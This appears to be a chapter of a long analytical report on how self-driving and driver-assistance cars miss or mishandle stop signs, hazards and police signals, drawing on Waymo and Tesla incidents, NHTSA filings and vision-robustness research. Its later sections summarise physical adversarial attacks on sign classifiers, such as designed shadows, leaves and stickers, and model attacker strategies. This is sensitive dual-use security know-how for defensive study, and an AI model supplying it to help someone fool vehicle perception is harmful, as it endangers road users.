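Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* gives Waymo's account of an incident on 20 November 2026. An officer strung police tape from a traffic pole to a patrol car while an empty Waymo waited to turn right. The tape came loose and fell to the road, and the Waymo inched forward. The officer then stepped in front of it and signalled, and it stopped. The station itself reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. If Waymo's version is correct, the incident is close to Gilmer's fallen sign, because the car treated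 the absence of a barrier as permission to go.

A fallen street sign can also be an obstacle. In November 2025, a Waymo in Culver City, California, ran over one at 39 miles an hour and needed a tow truck. It is unclear from the company's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13193* (2025) whether the car had detected the sign. A sign lying flat is hard to detect because it rises so little above the road that lidar has almost no shape to measure.

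Larger debris is easier to detect, but detecting it does not always prevent a crash. In Tempe, Arizona, a Waymo detected a large fallen branch in its lane and braked, and the car behind hit the Waymo. NHTSA's *Report 30270-5997* gives the Waymo's speed as 3 miles an hour. In Orlando, Florida, a branch broke off and fell into a Waymo's lane. The car braked but still hit the branch, at 9 miles an hour according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14441*. It may have had too little road left to stop, even if perception and planning both worked.

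### Branches, snow and parked lorries

A branch swaying in front of a sign hides it in only some frames. Whether the tracker can recover the sign depends on how long each gap lasts. The table takes the three tracker settings that Wang and colleagues considered and applies them to a car travelling at 30 miles an hour with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. It assumes that the tracker has already accepted the sign.

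| Sign hidden for | Frames missed | Distance covered | Apollo (drops after 6 misses) | Autoware.AI (drops after 5) | Research setting (drops after 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 | 1.3 m | Keeps the sign | Keeps the sign | Keeps the sign |
| 0.5 s | 15 | 6.7 m | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps the sign |
| 1 s | 30 | 13.4 m | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps the sign |
| 2 s | 60 | 26.8 m | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

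Apollo's tracker may do no harm by dropping the sign, depending on when the gust comes. Once the branch swings back, the tracker needs only four detections, or about an eighth of a second, to accept the sign again. If a gust hides the sign for one second while the car goes from 35 to 22 metres away, the car still has 7 metres, or about 15 frames, to detect the sign before it has to brake hard at 15 metres. If the same gust comes one second later, it hides the sign from 22 metres to about 9. The tracker then drops the sign at around 19 metres and accepts it again at around 7, when the car can no longer stop at the line. With the research setting, or with spatial memorization, the car would keep the sign in memory and stop.

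Whether misses cluster matters as much for branches as for stickers. If a swaying branch hides a sign half the time, for one second at a stretch, Apollo's tracker loses the sign on every sway. If the same number of misses were spread at random, the chance that any given six frames in a row were all misses would be only 1.6 per cent.

Snow stuck to the face of a sign stays there for the car's whole approach, so the tracker gets no clear frames. The sign's outline often stays visible, and a driver who knows that only stop signs are octagonal will stop for a white octagon. A detector may also recognize the sign if its training images included snow-covered signs. Otherwise, the input is out of distribution and the detector's output is hard to predict.

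A parked lorry can hide the sign until the car is close, which leaves little room to brake. Suppose the sign stands 4 metres to the right of the camera's path, and the near side of the lorry is 2 metres to the right of it. The lorry's front corner blocks the view until the car's distance from the sign is less than twice the gap between the lorry and the sign. If the lorry stands 6 metres before the sign, the sign first comes into the camera's view at 12 metres. A car at 30 miles an hour needs 15 metres to stop. Changing the tracker's settings doesn't help, because the tracker has no earlier detection of the sign to keep. To stop in time, the car would have to slow down for the lorry itself or have the intersection on its map.

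Moving traffic can also hide a person whose orders the car is following. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports, from Waymo's recall filing, that the car stopped completely at the stop line. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

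The car had detected the officer and recognised the signal. AutoSpies supposes that it lost the order once the officer was out of view, which the sequence of events makes likely. A stop sign is easier for a car to keep track of, because it stays in one place and always means the same thing. An officer's signal holds only until the officer gives another, and the car cannot detect the next one while a lorry is in the way. The cautious rule would be to wait until the officer is visible again.

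### Glare, fog, dirt and flashing lights

Glare destroys information before any software processes the image. If low sun pushes the pixels for both the car ahead and the road behind it to their maximum value, both come out white, and no detector can find an edge between them.

Fog weakens contrast gradually. In uniform fog, an object at distance D keeps a share

e^(−βD)

of its contrast with the background, where β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 50 metres, a stop sign keeps 41 per cent of its contrast at 15 metres, 22 per cent at 25 metres and 7 per cent at 45 metres. The loss is therefore greatest at the distances from which the car would need to brake gently.

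Dirt on the lens or windscreen stays in one place in the picture while the sign moves through it. A sign 4 metres to the right of the car's path and D metres ahead appears 4f/D pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000, a smear that covers the pixels from 180 to 270 to the right of centre, and is tall enough, hides the middle of the sign from about 22 to 15 metres away. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers that distance in about half a second. The smear hides the sign at every intersection with a similar layout until somebody cleans the glass.

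The best-documented failures of this kind involve Tesla's driver assistance. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which completed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026, reports nine such crashes in all. The agency learned of some of the additional crashes from Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

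That is a perception error, but NHTSA alleges a defect in a separate function of Tesla's cars, which should recognize when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognize common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Without such a check, the planner responds to an image in which glare hides the car ahead as it would to an image of an empty road.

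In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as airborne particles or light that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keep it from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The agency considers glare, fog and dust relatively common. It also writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

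Tesla began developing a better version of the warning function on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. The company concluded that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, it also claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars. In the July letter, the agency asked for test results on the update and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's cars no longer use radar, and NHTSA considers the document relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras.

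These nine crashes do not yield a failure rate. The second stage of the investigation, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), but the agency had to ask Tesla how many miles they had driven with FSD switched on. It also suspects that the crash count is too low, because Tesla could not uniformly identify all relevant crashes from its data. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

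Flashing lights disrupt a detector more than their brightness alone would suggest. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency vehicle lighting, tested whether the colour of the lights matters by mounting them on the roof of a grey Ford Fiesta and filming it with a phone from 5 metres away. It recorded 30 seconds at 24 frames a second with the lights off, and the same again with blue, yellow and red lights. It then ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the frames and compared its confidence in detecting the car as a vehicle. Confidence was higher with the lights off. With the lights on, it varied much more from frame to frame, whatever their colour.

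The variation is the worse of the two effects. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a steady drop from 95 to 85 changes nothing, but a swing between 95 and 40 repeatedly removes the car from the output. Suppose the lamps flash twice a second and confidence stays below the threshold for half of each cycle. Each gap then lasts a quarter of a second, or seven to eight frames at 30 frames a second, long enough for Apollo's tracker to drop the vehicle. The colour test used one parked car, one phone and one detector at close range, so it cannot show how often this would happen on a road. Failing to detect a stationary police car or fire engine could be dangerous, since these vehicles often stand in live traffic lanes.

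Researchers use corruption benchmarks to compare how well detectors work in bad conditions. They add digital snow, fog, blur or noise at several strengths to test pictures with known contents, then measure how far each detector's score falls. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) presented an early benchmark of this kind for driving. It came with free software that applies the corruptions to any picture, so that other teams could test their own detectors. A second program, intended to make detectors more robust, redraws training pictures in other visual styles.

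A usual summary is the average score over all corruptions and strengths, divided by the score on clean pictures:

relative score = (average of P(c, s) over all c and s) / P(clean).

Here P(c, s) is the score under corruption c at strength s. A detector that scores 40 on clean pictures and averages 20 on corrupted ones keeps half its performance. The average weights every corruption equally, however rare it is on real roads, though a carmaker in Arizona should care more about dust than snow. The average also comes from single pictures, so it doesn't show whether misses occur in scattered frames or many in a row. Digital fog may also differ from real fog, particularly if the program adds the same haze to near and distant objects.

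### Genuine objects that mislead

Some scenes mislead a car although the sensors work and every object is real. One of Gilmer's examples is a sign printed on a shirt, and a billboard with a photograph of a stop sign could have the same effect. The software estimates a stop sign's distance from its width in the camera image, assuming the sign is 76 centimetres wide, so a 25-centimetre sign on the shirt of a pedestrian 10 metres away appears to be 30 metres away. Lidar measures the distance as 10 metres, and the software could reject the sign because the two distances disagree. A car with one forward camera and no lidar has to rely on context, such as the pedestrian wearing the shirt.

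Other objects in a scene can also cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Rosenfeld, who moved an object around at random in the background of a picture and found that detectors occasionally missed or mislabelled other objects in it. On a road, a parked trailer or a new advertisement might cause a detector to miss or mislabel a nearby sign, even without covering it.

Traffic lights without power are a more common problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars froze mid-ride across the city, and that videos showed several of them in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to the photo caption, one Waymo could not detect the traffic lights.

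Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the event differently. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also request a confirmation check before it went ahead. So many cars requested checks at once that responses were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo has an interest in this explanation and doesn't say how many cars waited or for how long, but the explanation is still more plausible than the caption. A car that had not detected a signal would probably have driven on, as it would past a missing stop sign, and these cars stopped.

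So the cars mostly perceived the dark signals correctly and had a sensible rule for them, but the rule failed because too many requests arrived at once. Suppose the company can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait ten minutes. In a smaller outage with 25 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue. Waymo reports that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. The company has since begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can decide more often without sending a request.

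### Correct perception, wrong action

Several of Waymo's recalls describe cars that had detected the hazard. In the clearest example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down without stopping after it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. Training on more pictures of floods would not have fixed this, because the software already recognized the water.

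School buses are a similar case. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymos that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. They must have detected the bus or its signals, since they had no other reason to stop. Waymo updated the software, but according to The Straits Times, most of the violations NHTSA was looking into a year later had happened after the update, so either the update addressed the wrong cause or there was more than one.

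Waymo did not separate the two kinds of error in its account of construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it states that its cars might enter a closed part of a freeway at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars near Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May. A single cone on the bonnet stopped a Waymo in 2023, so the software did react to cones, but it did not reliably treat a row of them as the edge of a closed road.

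The problem came back, with eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. None caused a collision. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways in the rest of the country while it worked on a fix.

These filings suggest that driverless cars with several kinds of sensor fail more often in deciding what to do than in detecting what is there. But the sample is skewed. A car that stops for a bus and then drives on attracts attention, and the recording shows that it had detected the bus. A car that passes an overgrown stop sign on an empty street at night may lead to no complaint or crash report.

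Crashes at red lights with Tesla's software switched on are harder to classify. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into them and other traffic violations, titled *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency's text, reproduced in Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*, describes six crashes in which a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the crashes, the car had first stopped completely.

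A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it has usually detected the light at first. It may then have made a perception error, by losing track of the light or mistaking another lane's green light for its own, or a planning error, by deciding to go for some other reason. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place caused them, such as the position of the signals. Tesla has since taken action there, though NHTSA's summary gives no details.

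The most serious stop-sign case also remains unexplained. Electrek reports that a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's driver. Local news treated the crash as human error, but Tesla had reported it to NHTSA as one involving driver assistance. Companies must file such a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have taken over. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 400 metres in that time. To find the cause, investigators would need to know when the system was last in control, whether its cameras had detected the sign, and whether it had planned to stop.

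## How natural failures and deliberate attacks compare

The failures in the regulators' files happened without an attacker. If attacks exploit the same weaknesses in the software, a remedy for one problem should also help with the other. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found a mathematical link between natural failures and attacks, at least when the failures come from random noise and the attacks are very small designed changes.

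### From random noise to the nearest error

A camera in poor light adds noise to its picture. Researchers usually simulate this with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of the values change by less than 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255.

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The pictures that a classifier gets wrong fill some region of this space. Ford and colleagues began with the simplest shape, a half-space, in which a flat boundary separates the correct pictures from the errors. Let D be the distance from an unaltered picture to that boundary. Noise pushes the picture in every direction at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. That movement also follows a bell curve with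 standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate is therefore

p = Φ(−D/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Solving for D gives

D = −s × Φ⁻¹(p).

For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so with s = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise typically moves a picture with n values much further, by s√n. That distance is 5.54 for the example Ford and colleagues give, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and about 39 for one of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If random changes of that size to the larger picture cause an error once in a hundred tries, a designed change about 170 times smaller is enough to cause one. Spread evenly over the picture, the designed change would alter each value by only 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 255.

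Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1 per cent of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicted. The errors that networks make in noise are therefore enough to explain roughly how close small adversarial examples are to the original pictures.

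The formula can still be well off for a single picture. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted one particular kind of error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. This would happen if the boundary curved towards the picture in some directions.

The assumption failed altogether for Madry's model for reading handwritten digits, which Gilmer and colleagues had fooled with a single line. Training had made it resistant to small changes, but in strong noise it read only 78.2 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes without making the model better at reading digits.

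Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for an error region of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate p below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. However, the theorem applies to pictures that already contain noise, and does not establish the distance from the clean picture to an error.

Small accidental changes can also do a lot of damage. A model that Ford and colleagues had trained on noisy pictures recognized 57 per cent of photographs with very strong noise. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, reduced this to 10 per cent, although people can hardly see the difference.

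*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the link between noise and small changes as a defence. The defended system classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The larger the share of copies that receive this label, the larger the change that the system provably withstands. If 99 per cent of all possible copies would receive the same label at s = 0.1, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of 0.23, the same figure as in the half-space example.

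Such a guarantee covers changes far smaller than those a sticker makes. A white sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels of a stop sign's red field moves the image by a distance of about 25, over a hundred times the guaranteed distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise of s = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below one in a million billion for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Good performance in camera noise is therefore weak evidence that a sign detector resists stickers.

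Noise is more useful for exposing defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken, and none of them reduced errors on noisy images. If the designers had run this test, which needs only random trials, they would have had good reason to suspect that their defences only made errors harder for an attacker to find.

### Whether one kind of training helps with the other

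If the two kinds of error are linked, training a model on images with small designed changes (adversarial training) should also help it in bad weather. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths. The table shows the percentage of photographs each model labelled correctly, averaged over the five strengths.

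| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise, as in dim light | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur, as through frosted glass | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training raised the overall score by 4.6 points, mostly through gains on noise and glass blur. But it lowered accuracy on the three weather corruptions (snow, fog and changed brightness) by 8.4 points on average, and in the thickest fog accuracy fell from 76.6 to 44.2 per cent. A carmaker who looked only at the overall score would choose a model that does much worse in fog.

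*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains this pattern by separating each corruption into coarse and fine detail. Noise changes sharply from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast mostly change the picture over broad areas. An ordinary model is sensitive to all but the broadest changes. Training on noise or on small designed changes makes it much less sensitive to fine changes but more sensitive to broad ones. This explains the losses in fog, but not how to avoid them.

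The benefit also depends on how large the designed changes are. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the limit on the change and tested each model on the same corrupted photographs. An ordinary model labelled 74.6 per cent correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7 per cent with a limit of 1 step out of 255, but lowered it to 73.8 per cent with the usual limit of 8 steps, because the larger limit reduced accuracy on clean pictures too much. The setting that best resists an attacker is therefore not the best one for corrupted pictures.

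Even the improvement from adversarial training with small limits nearly vanished on larger photographs. On 100 categories from ImageNet, the ordinary model scored 47.5 per cent on corrupted pictures, and the two adversarially trained models scored 47.7 and 48.4 per cent. On the small photographs, all the methods that Kireev and colleagues compared made performance worse in fog and low contrast.

They also found that plain noise worked better when only half the training pictures contained it. Accuracy on the corrupted small photographs was then 85.0 per cent, compared with 80.5 when every training picture was noisy and 83.4 for the best adversarial training. The test included noise, which gives training on noise an advantage. Still, a carmaker can easily add random noise to pictures, and these results give little reason to prefer adversarial training if accidental corruption is the only concern.

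Occlusion needs separate treatment, because a branch across a sign removes information instead of distorting it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, included it among ten common disturbances by covering 5 to 15 per cent of each picture with a square. They trained classifiers on animal photographs and concluded that resistance to adversarial examples and resistance to common disturbances are independent. They also found that training on a single disturbance protected against another only when both were kinds of noise or both were kinds of blur. For example, a model trained on glass blur kept 96 per cent of its accuracy when the camera was out of focus, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model. However, training on a carefully chosen set of common disturbances could make a model more resistant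 to others outside that set.

Their designed changes were small and spread over the whole picture, unlike a sticker. *IPG* (2025) trained a detector on adversarial patches and reports that this significantly improved its resistance to both those patches and general occlusion. This is plausible because a patch also covers part of the picture, so the detector learns to recognize partly hidden objects. Patch training is therefore a better candidate than standard adversarial training for a remedy that works against both attacks and natural failures, at least those caused by branches and dirt, though it cannot help with a sign that lies on the ground.

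*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) confirms that such protection can be narrow. It retrained a newer type of network on either blurred or noisy pictures. Each model got better at handling the disturbance it had trained on, and improved more when the training examples were more severe. But training on one disturbance made almost no difference to how well a model handled the other. The paper calls this training adversarial, although the blur and noise were random rather than designed to fool the model.

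Another approach is to search for the worst case among realistic weather conditions instead of among pixel changes. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) applies this to traffic signs. It alters the training pictures with a learned model of snow or rain, and compares choosing the weather at random with choosing the version that most degrades recognition. This kind of training addresses a failure that cars actually encounter, but its success depends on how closely the simulated weather resembles real weather. Searching for the worst case also takes more computing than choosing examples at random.

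### Leaves and shadows

Leaves and shadows fall on signs naturally, but an attacker can also put them there. Such an attack is the non-suspicious case in Gilmer's taxonomy, where a change may be large as long as it looks innocent. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) proposed the leaf attack because investigators would struggle to prove that a leaf had not come from a nearby tree.

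The study paired one picture each of five American signs with one picture each of three kinds of leaf, for 15 pairs. A program placed a digital leaf at many positions on the sign, in several sizes and eight orientations, and kept the version that caused the most confident error. The target was LISA-CNN, the small classifier from the first sticker experiments.

| Sign | Leaves that caused an error | Wrong labels |
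|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 of 3 (maple) | Pedestrian crossing |
| Yield | 0 of 3 | None |
| Turn right | 3 of 3 | Pedestrian crossing, signal ahead, added lane |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 of 3 | Signal ahead |
| Merge | 3 of 3 | Pedestrian crossing |

The classifier misread 10 of the 15 pairs. Its confidence in the wrong label was about 97 per cent for the merge sign but only 59 per cent for the stop sign.

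These figures do not measure how often real leaves cause errors, because an attacker can search for a single placement that works, while a falling leaf lands wherever the wind takes it. If only one placement in 200 caused an error, a search of 400 independent placements would still succeed on 87 per cent of signs, by the same formula as for appearing attacks. Estimating the natural risk would require the share of all placements that caused an error, which Etim does not report, and a count of how often leaves stick to signs.

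The digital leaves were also very large, covering between a tenth and a half of the sign's area. On a 76-centimetre stop sign, even a square patch covering a tenth of the area is about 22 centimetres wide, larger than most maple leaves. One covering half is about 49 centimetres wide, and a driver would notice a leaf of that size.

Shadows are a more common hazard, since trees and poles cast them on signs every sunny day. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for triangular shadows that would make a classifier misread a sign. To make the shadows realistic, they used photographs to measure how much real shadows darken a surface. The search needed only the confidence score the classifier returned for each attempt, not access to its internals.

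With shadows of average darkness, the attack worked on 98.23 per cent of American test signs, after an average of about 91 attempts, and on 90.47 per cent of German ones, after about 127. Much fainter shadows still worked on 73 per cent of the American signs and 67 per cent of the German ones. Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25-mile-an-hour sign, then filmed the approach. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.9 per cent of them it read the limit as 35.

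This persistence would defeat a majority vote over frames. But the researchers cropped the sign by hand in every frame, a step that also made the first sticker attacks look stronger than they were. They filmed one sign outdoors and did not test a detector. The attack needs a single strong light source and cannot reliably produce a label the attacker chooses. An attacker would also have trouble getting confidence scores from a car, because its display shows at most the sign it has recognized.

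The sun's movement also limits how long a shadow works. In a simulation with eight German speed limit signs, Zhong and colleagues designed shadows to take effect at 8.30 in the morning. The errors lasted from less than a minute to several minutes before the shadow moved. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use this to cause errors only during rush hour. Errors from a natural shadow could be hard to diagnose for the same reason, because an engineer who visited the sign at noon would find nothing wrong.

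Zhong and colleagues also tested whether training on ordinary shadows protects classifiers against designed ones. They retrained both classifiers on signs with random shadows, which hardly affected accuracy on unshaded signs. The share of attacks that failed rose from 1.73 to 40.93 per cent for American signs and from 9.53 to 25.57 per cent for German ones. Successful attacks on the American signs took about 850 attempts on average, up from 91. Training on natural variation therefore helped, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded on 59 per cent of American signs and 74 per cent of German ones.

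Researchers often just assume that such changes look innocent. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial* (2023) surveyed 20 papers that claimed a natural or stealthy attack. Eleven contained no experiment to support the claim, and only five reported people's judgments of it.

### Expected harm

The experiments compare how easily different changes fool a model, but a carmaker also has to consider how often its cars will encounter them and what happens next. A simple estimate is

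expected harm = n × q × h.

Here n is the number of times per year that a car in the fleet encounters the problem, q is the chance that the car then runs the sign, and h is the average number of injury crashes each time a car runs the sign. An attack's success rate against a single component cannot be used as q, because Wang and colleagues recorded a rate of 71.2 per cent for a sticker that never made the simulated car run the sign.

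All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a fleet approaches stop signs 100 million times a year, and that the sign is missing, hidden or unreadable in one approach in 10,000, or 10,000 times a year. If the car runs the sign in 2 per cent of these cases, often because its map lacks the sign, and one run in 50 ends in an injury crash, natural failures cause 4 injury crashes a year.

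Now suppose that attackers put adversarial stickers on five stop signs a year, and that 100 cars from the fleet pass each one before somebody removes it. If the sticker works on 10 per cent of the cars, and a car that runs the sign is as likely to crash as before, attacks cause 1 crash a year. Natural failures then cause four times as many crashes, even though the average attack is five times as likely to make a car run the sign.

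The table shows the effect of changing one assumption about the attack at a time, then two together. In the last column, the company reroutes its cars or repairs the sign after the first crash at each site, so each attacked sign causes at most one crash. Such repairs would hardly change the natural total, because the encounters behind it are spread over many signs.

| Invented case | Encounters (n) | Chance of running the sign (q) | Crashes per sign run (h) | Expected crashes a year | With a fix after the first crash |
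|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures | 10,000 | 2% | 0.02 | 4 | About 4 |
| Five attacks at average intersections | 500 | 10% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attackers choose dangerous intersections | 500 | 10% | 0.11 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Stickers stay up five times as long | 2,500 | 10% | 0.02 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Attackers test and improve the stickers first | 500 | 80% | 0.02 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Attackers copy the sticker to 50 signs | 5,000 | 10% | 0.02 | 10 | 9.1 |
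| Dangerous intersections and tested stickers | 500 | 80% | 0.11 | 44 | 5.0 |

The attacker's choice of place matters because crash risk can vary widely between intersections. Suppose that each time a car runs the sign, it causes an average of 0.01 crashes at nine of ten intersections and 0.11 at the tenth. The average across all ten is 0.02. This describes natural failures fairly well because wind and rust damage signs at all ten, but an attacker who wants a crash will choose the tenth. Multiplying averages also underestimates the risk from an attack when the same intersection is both dangerous and easy to attack, for example because fast traffic leaves the car little room to brake.

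Repetition adds to the harm only until someone responds. Without a response, the combination in the last row produces nearly nine crashes at each attacked sign, which is implausible for a company that reviews its crashes. If the company fixes the problem after the first crash at each sign, the five attacks cause about five crashes however well the stickers work. An attacker then gains little from a better sticker and much more from attacking additional signs. A company that investigated every time a car ran a stop sign, even without a crash, would reduce the total further.

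Natural failures repeat too. Low sun blinds cars at the same intersection at the same hour, and branches hide a sign until somebody cuts them. Natural failures can also affect a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. But attackers, unlike nature, can adapt to a repair. Suppose that a software update cuts both chances of running a sign to a tenth of what they were. Natural failures then cause 0.4 crashes a year instead of 4, and the improvement lasts as long as the roads and the weather stay much the same. Attackers who can test the new software, however, may find another sticker that works as well as the old one did. Finding one is easier for cars on public sale than for driverless taxis.

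The strongest reason to worry about rare attackers is that cars with the same software share the same weakness, so one attack can work on a whole fleet. McAfee's strip of tape shows that a working attack can be simple enough for anyone to copy, although it worked only on cars with a particular old camera. Most published stickers are harder to reuse. In the four-car test, only one model missed any of the altered stop signs, so a sticker that works on one company's cars may not work on another's.

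An attacker who puts stickers on 50 signs has to visit each one, and could unbolt the signs instead. Stickers are the better choice only if the attacker wants to harm a single company's cars or avoid notice for weeks.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Five sticker attacks a year would be more than anyone has reported, since none are known outside tests. In published tests, the chance that a sticker makes a car run a sign ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the pattern, the speed and the detector. The nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust did happen, but they are not enough to calculate a rate of natural failure. Natural failures clearly do more harm on the present record, but a few capable attackers could change that within a year, while the harm from natural conditions is unlikely to change so quickly.

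## Designing and certifying cars for missing signs and for attackers

A carmaker can choose safeguards without knowing how common attackers are, because some safeguards work whatever has happened to the sign. A hypothetical junction helps compare them. A side street with a stop sign and a 30 mph limit crosses a main road that has priority and carries traffic at 45 mph. The side street's sign could fall, or a sticker could hide it from the detector. Someone could put up a false stop sign on the main road, or the town could have installed the side street's sign too recently for it to be on the car's map.

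The entries in the table follow from how each safeguard works, not from road tests.

| Safeguard | Fallen sign | Sign hidden by a sticker | False sign on the main road | New sign missing from the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Car stops if the map has the sign | Car stops if the map has the sign | Map shows no sign, but the false sign could be a new one | No help |
| Detection of cross traffic | Car gives way to vehicles it detects in time | Same | Does not prevent the needless stop | Useful if the detector misses the sign |
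| Slowing at unclear junctions | More time to detect cross traffic | Same | A gentler needless stop | Useful if the detector misses the sign |
| Independent sensors | Can detect cross traffic, but not the sign | Lidar may still register the plate | Can expose a projected sign, but not a metal one | Can confirm that there is a plate |
| Safe stop | Only if the car registers a problem | Same | May leave the car standing in a fast lane | Only if the car registers a problem |
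| Remote assistance | A person may notice the bare post | A person can read the sign | A person may see that it does not belong there | A person can confirm it and report the gap in the map |

### Maps, sightlines and fallbacks

A stored map protects the car only if the software has a sensible rule for when the map and the camera disagree. One rule is to stop if either shows a stop sign. Suppose the map lacks one sign in 200 and the camera's detector misses one in 500. If these errors are independent, the car misses one sign in 100,000. When a sign has fallen to the ground or a sticker hides it completely, the detector always misses it, and the risk rises to one in 200. Another rule is to stop only if both show a sign. The car would then ignore a false sign that isn't on the map, but it would also run every stop sign that is fallen, hidden or too new to be on the map.

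The either-source rule causes some needless stops. These are usually less serious than missed stops, though a pickup truck did hit the Waymo that stopped for a leaning sign. For speed limits, the car can similarly follow the lower of the map's limit and the camera's reading. A car whose map gave a limit of 35 mph would then have ignored the 85 that the camera read because of McAfee's tape.

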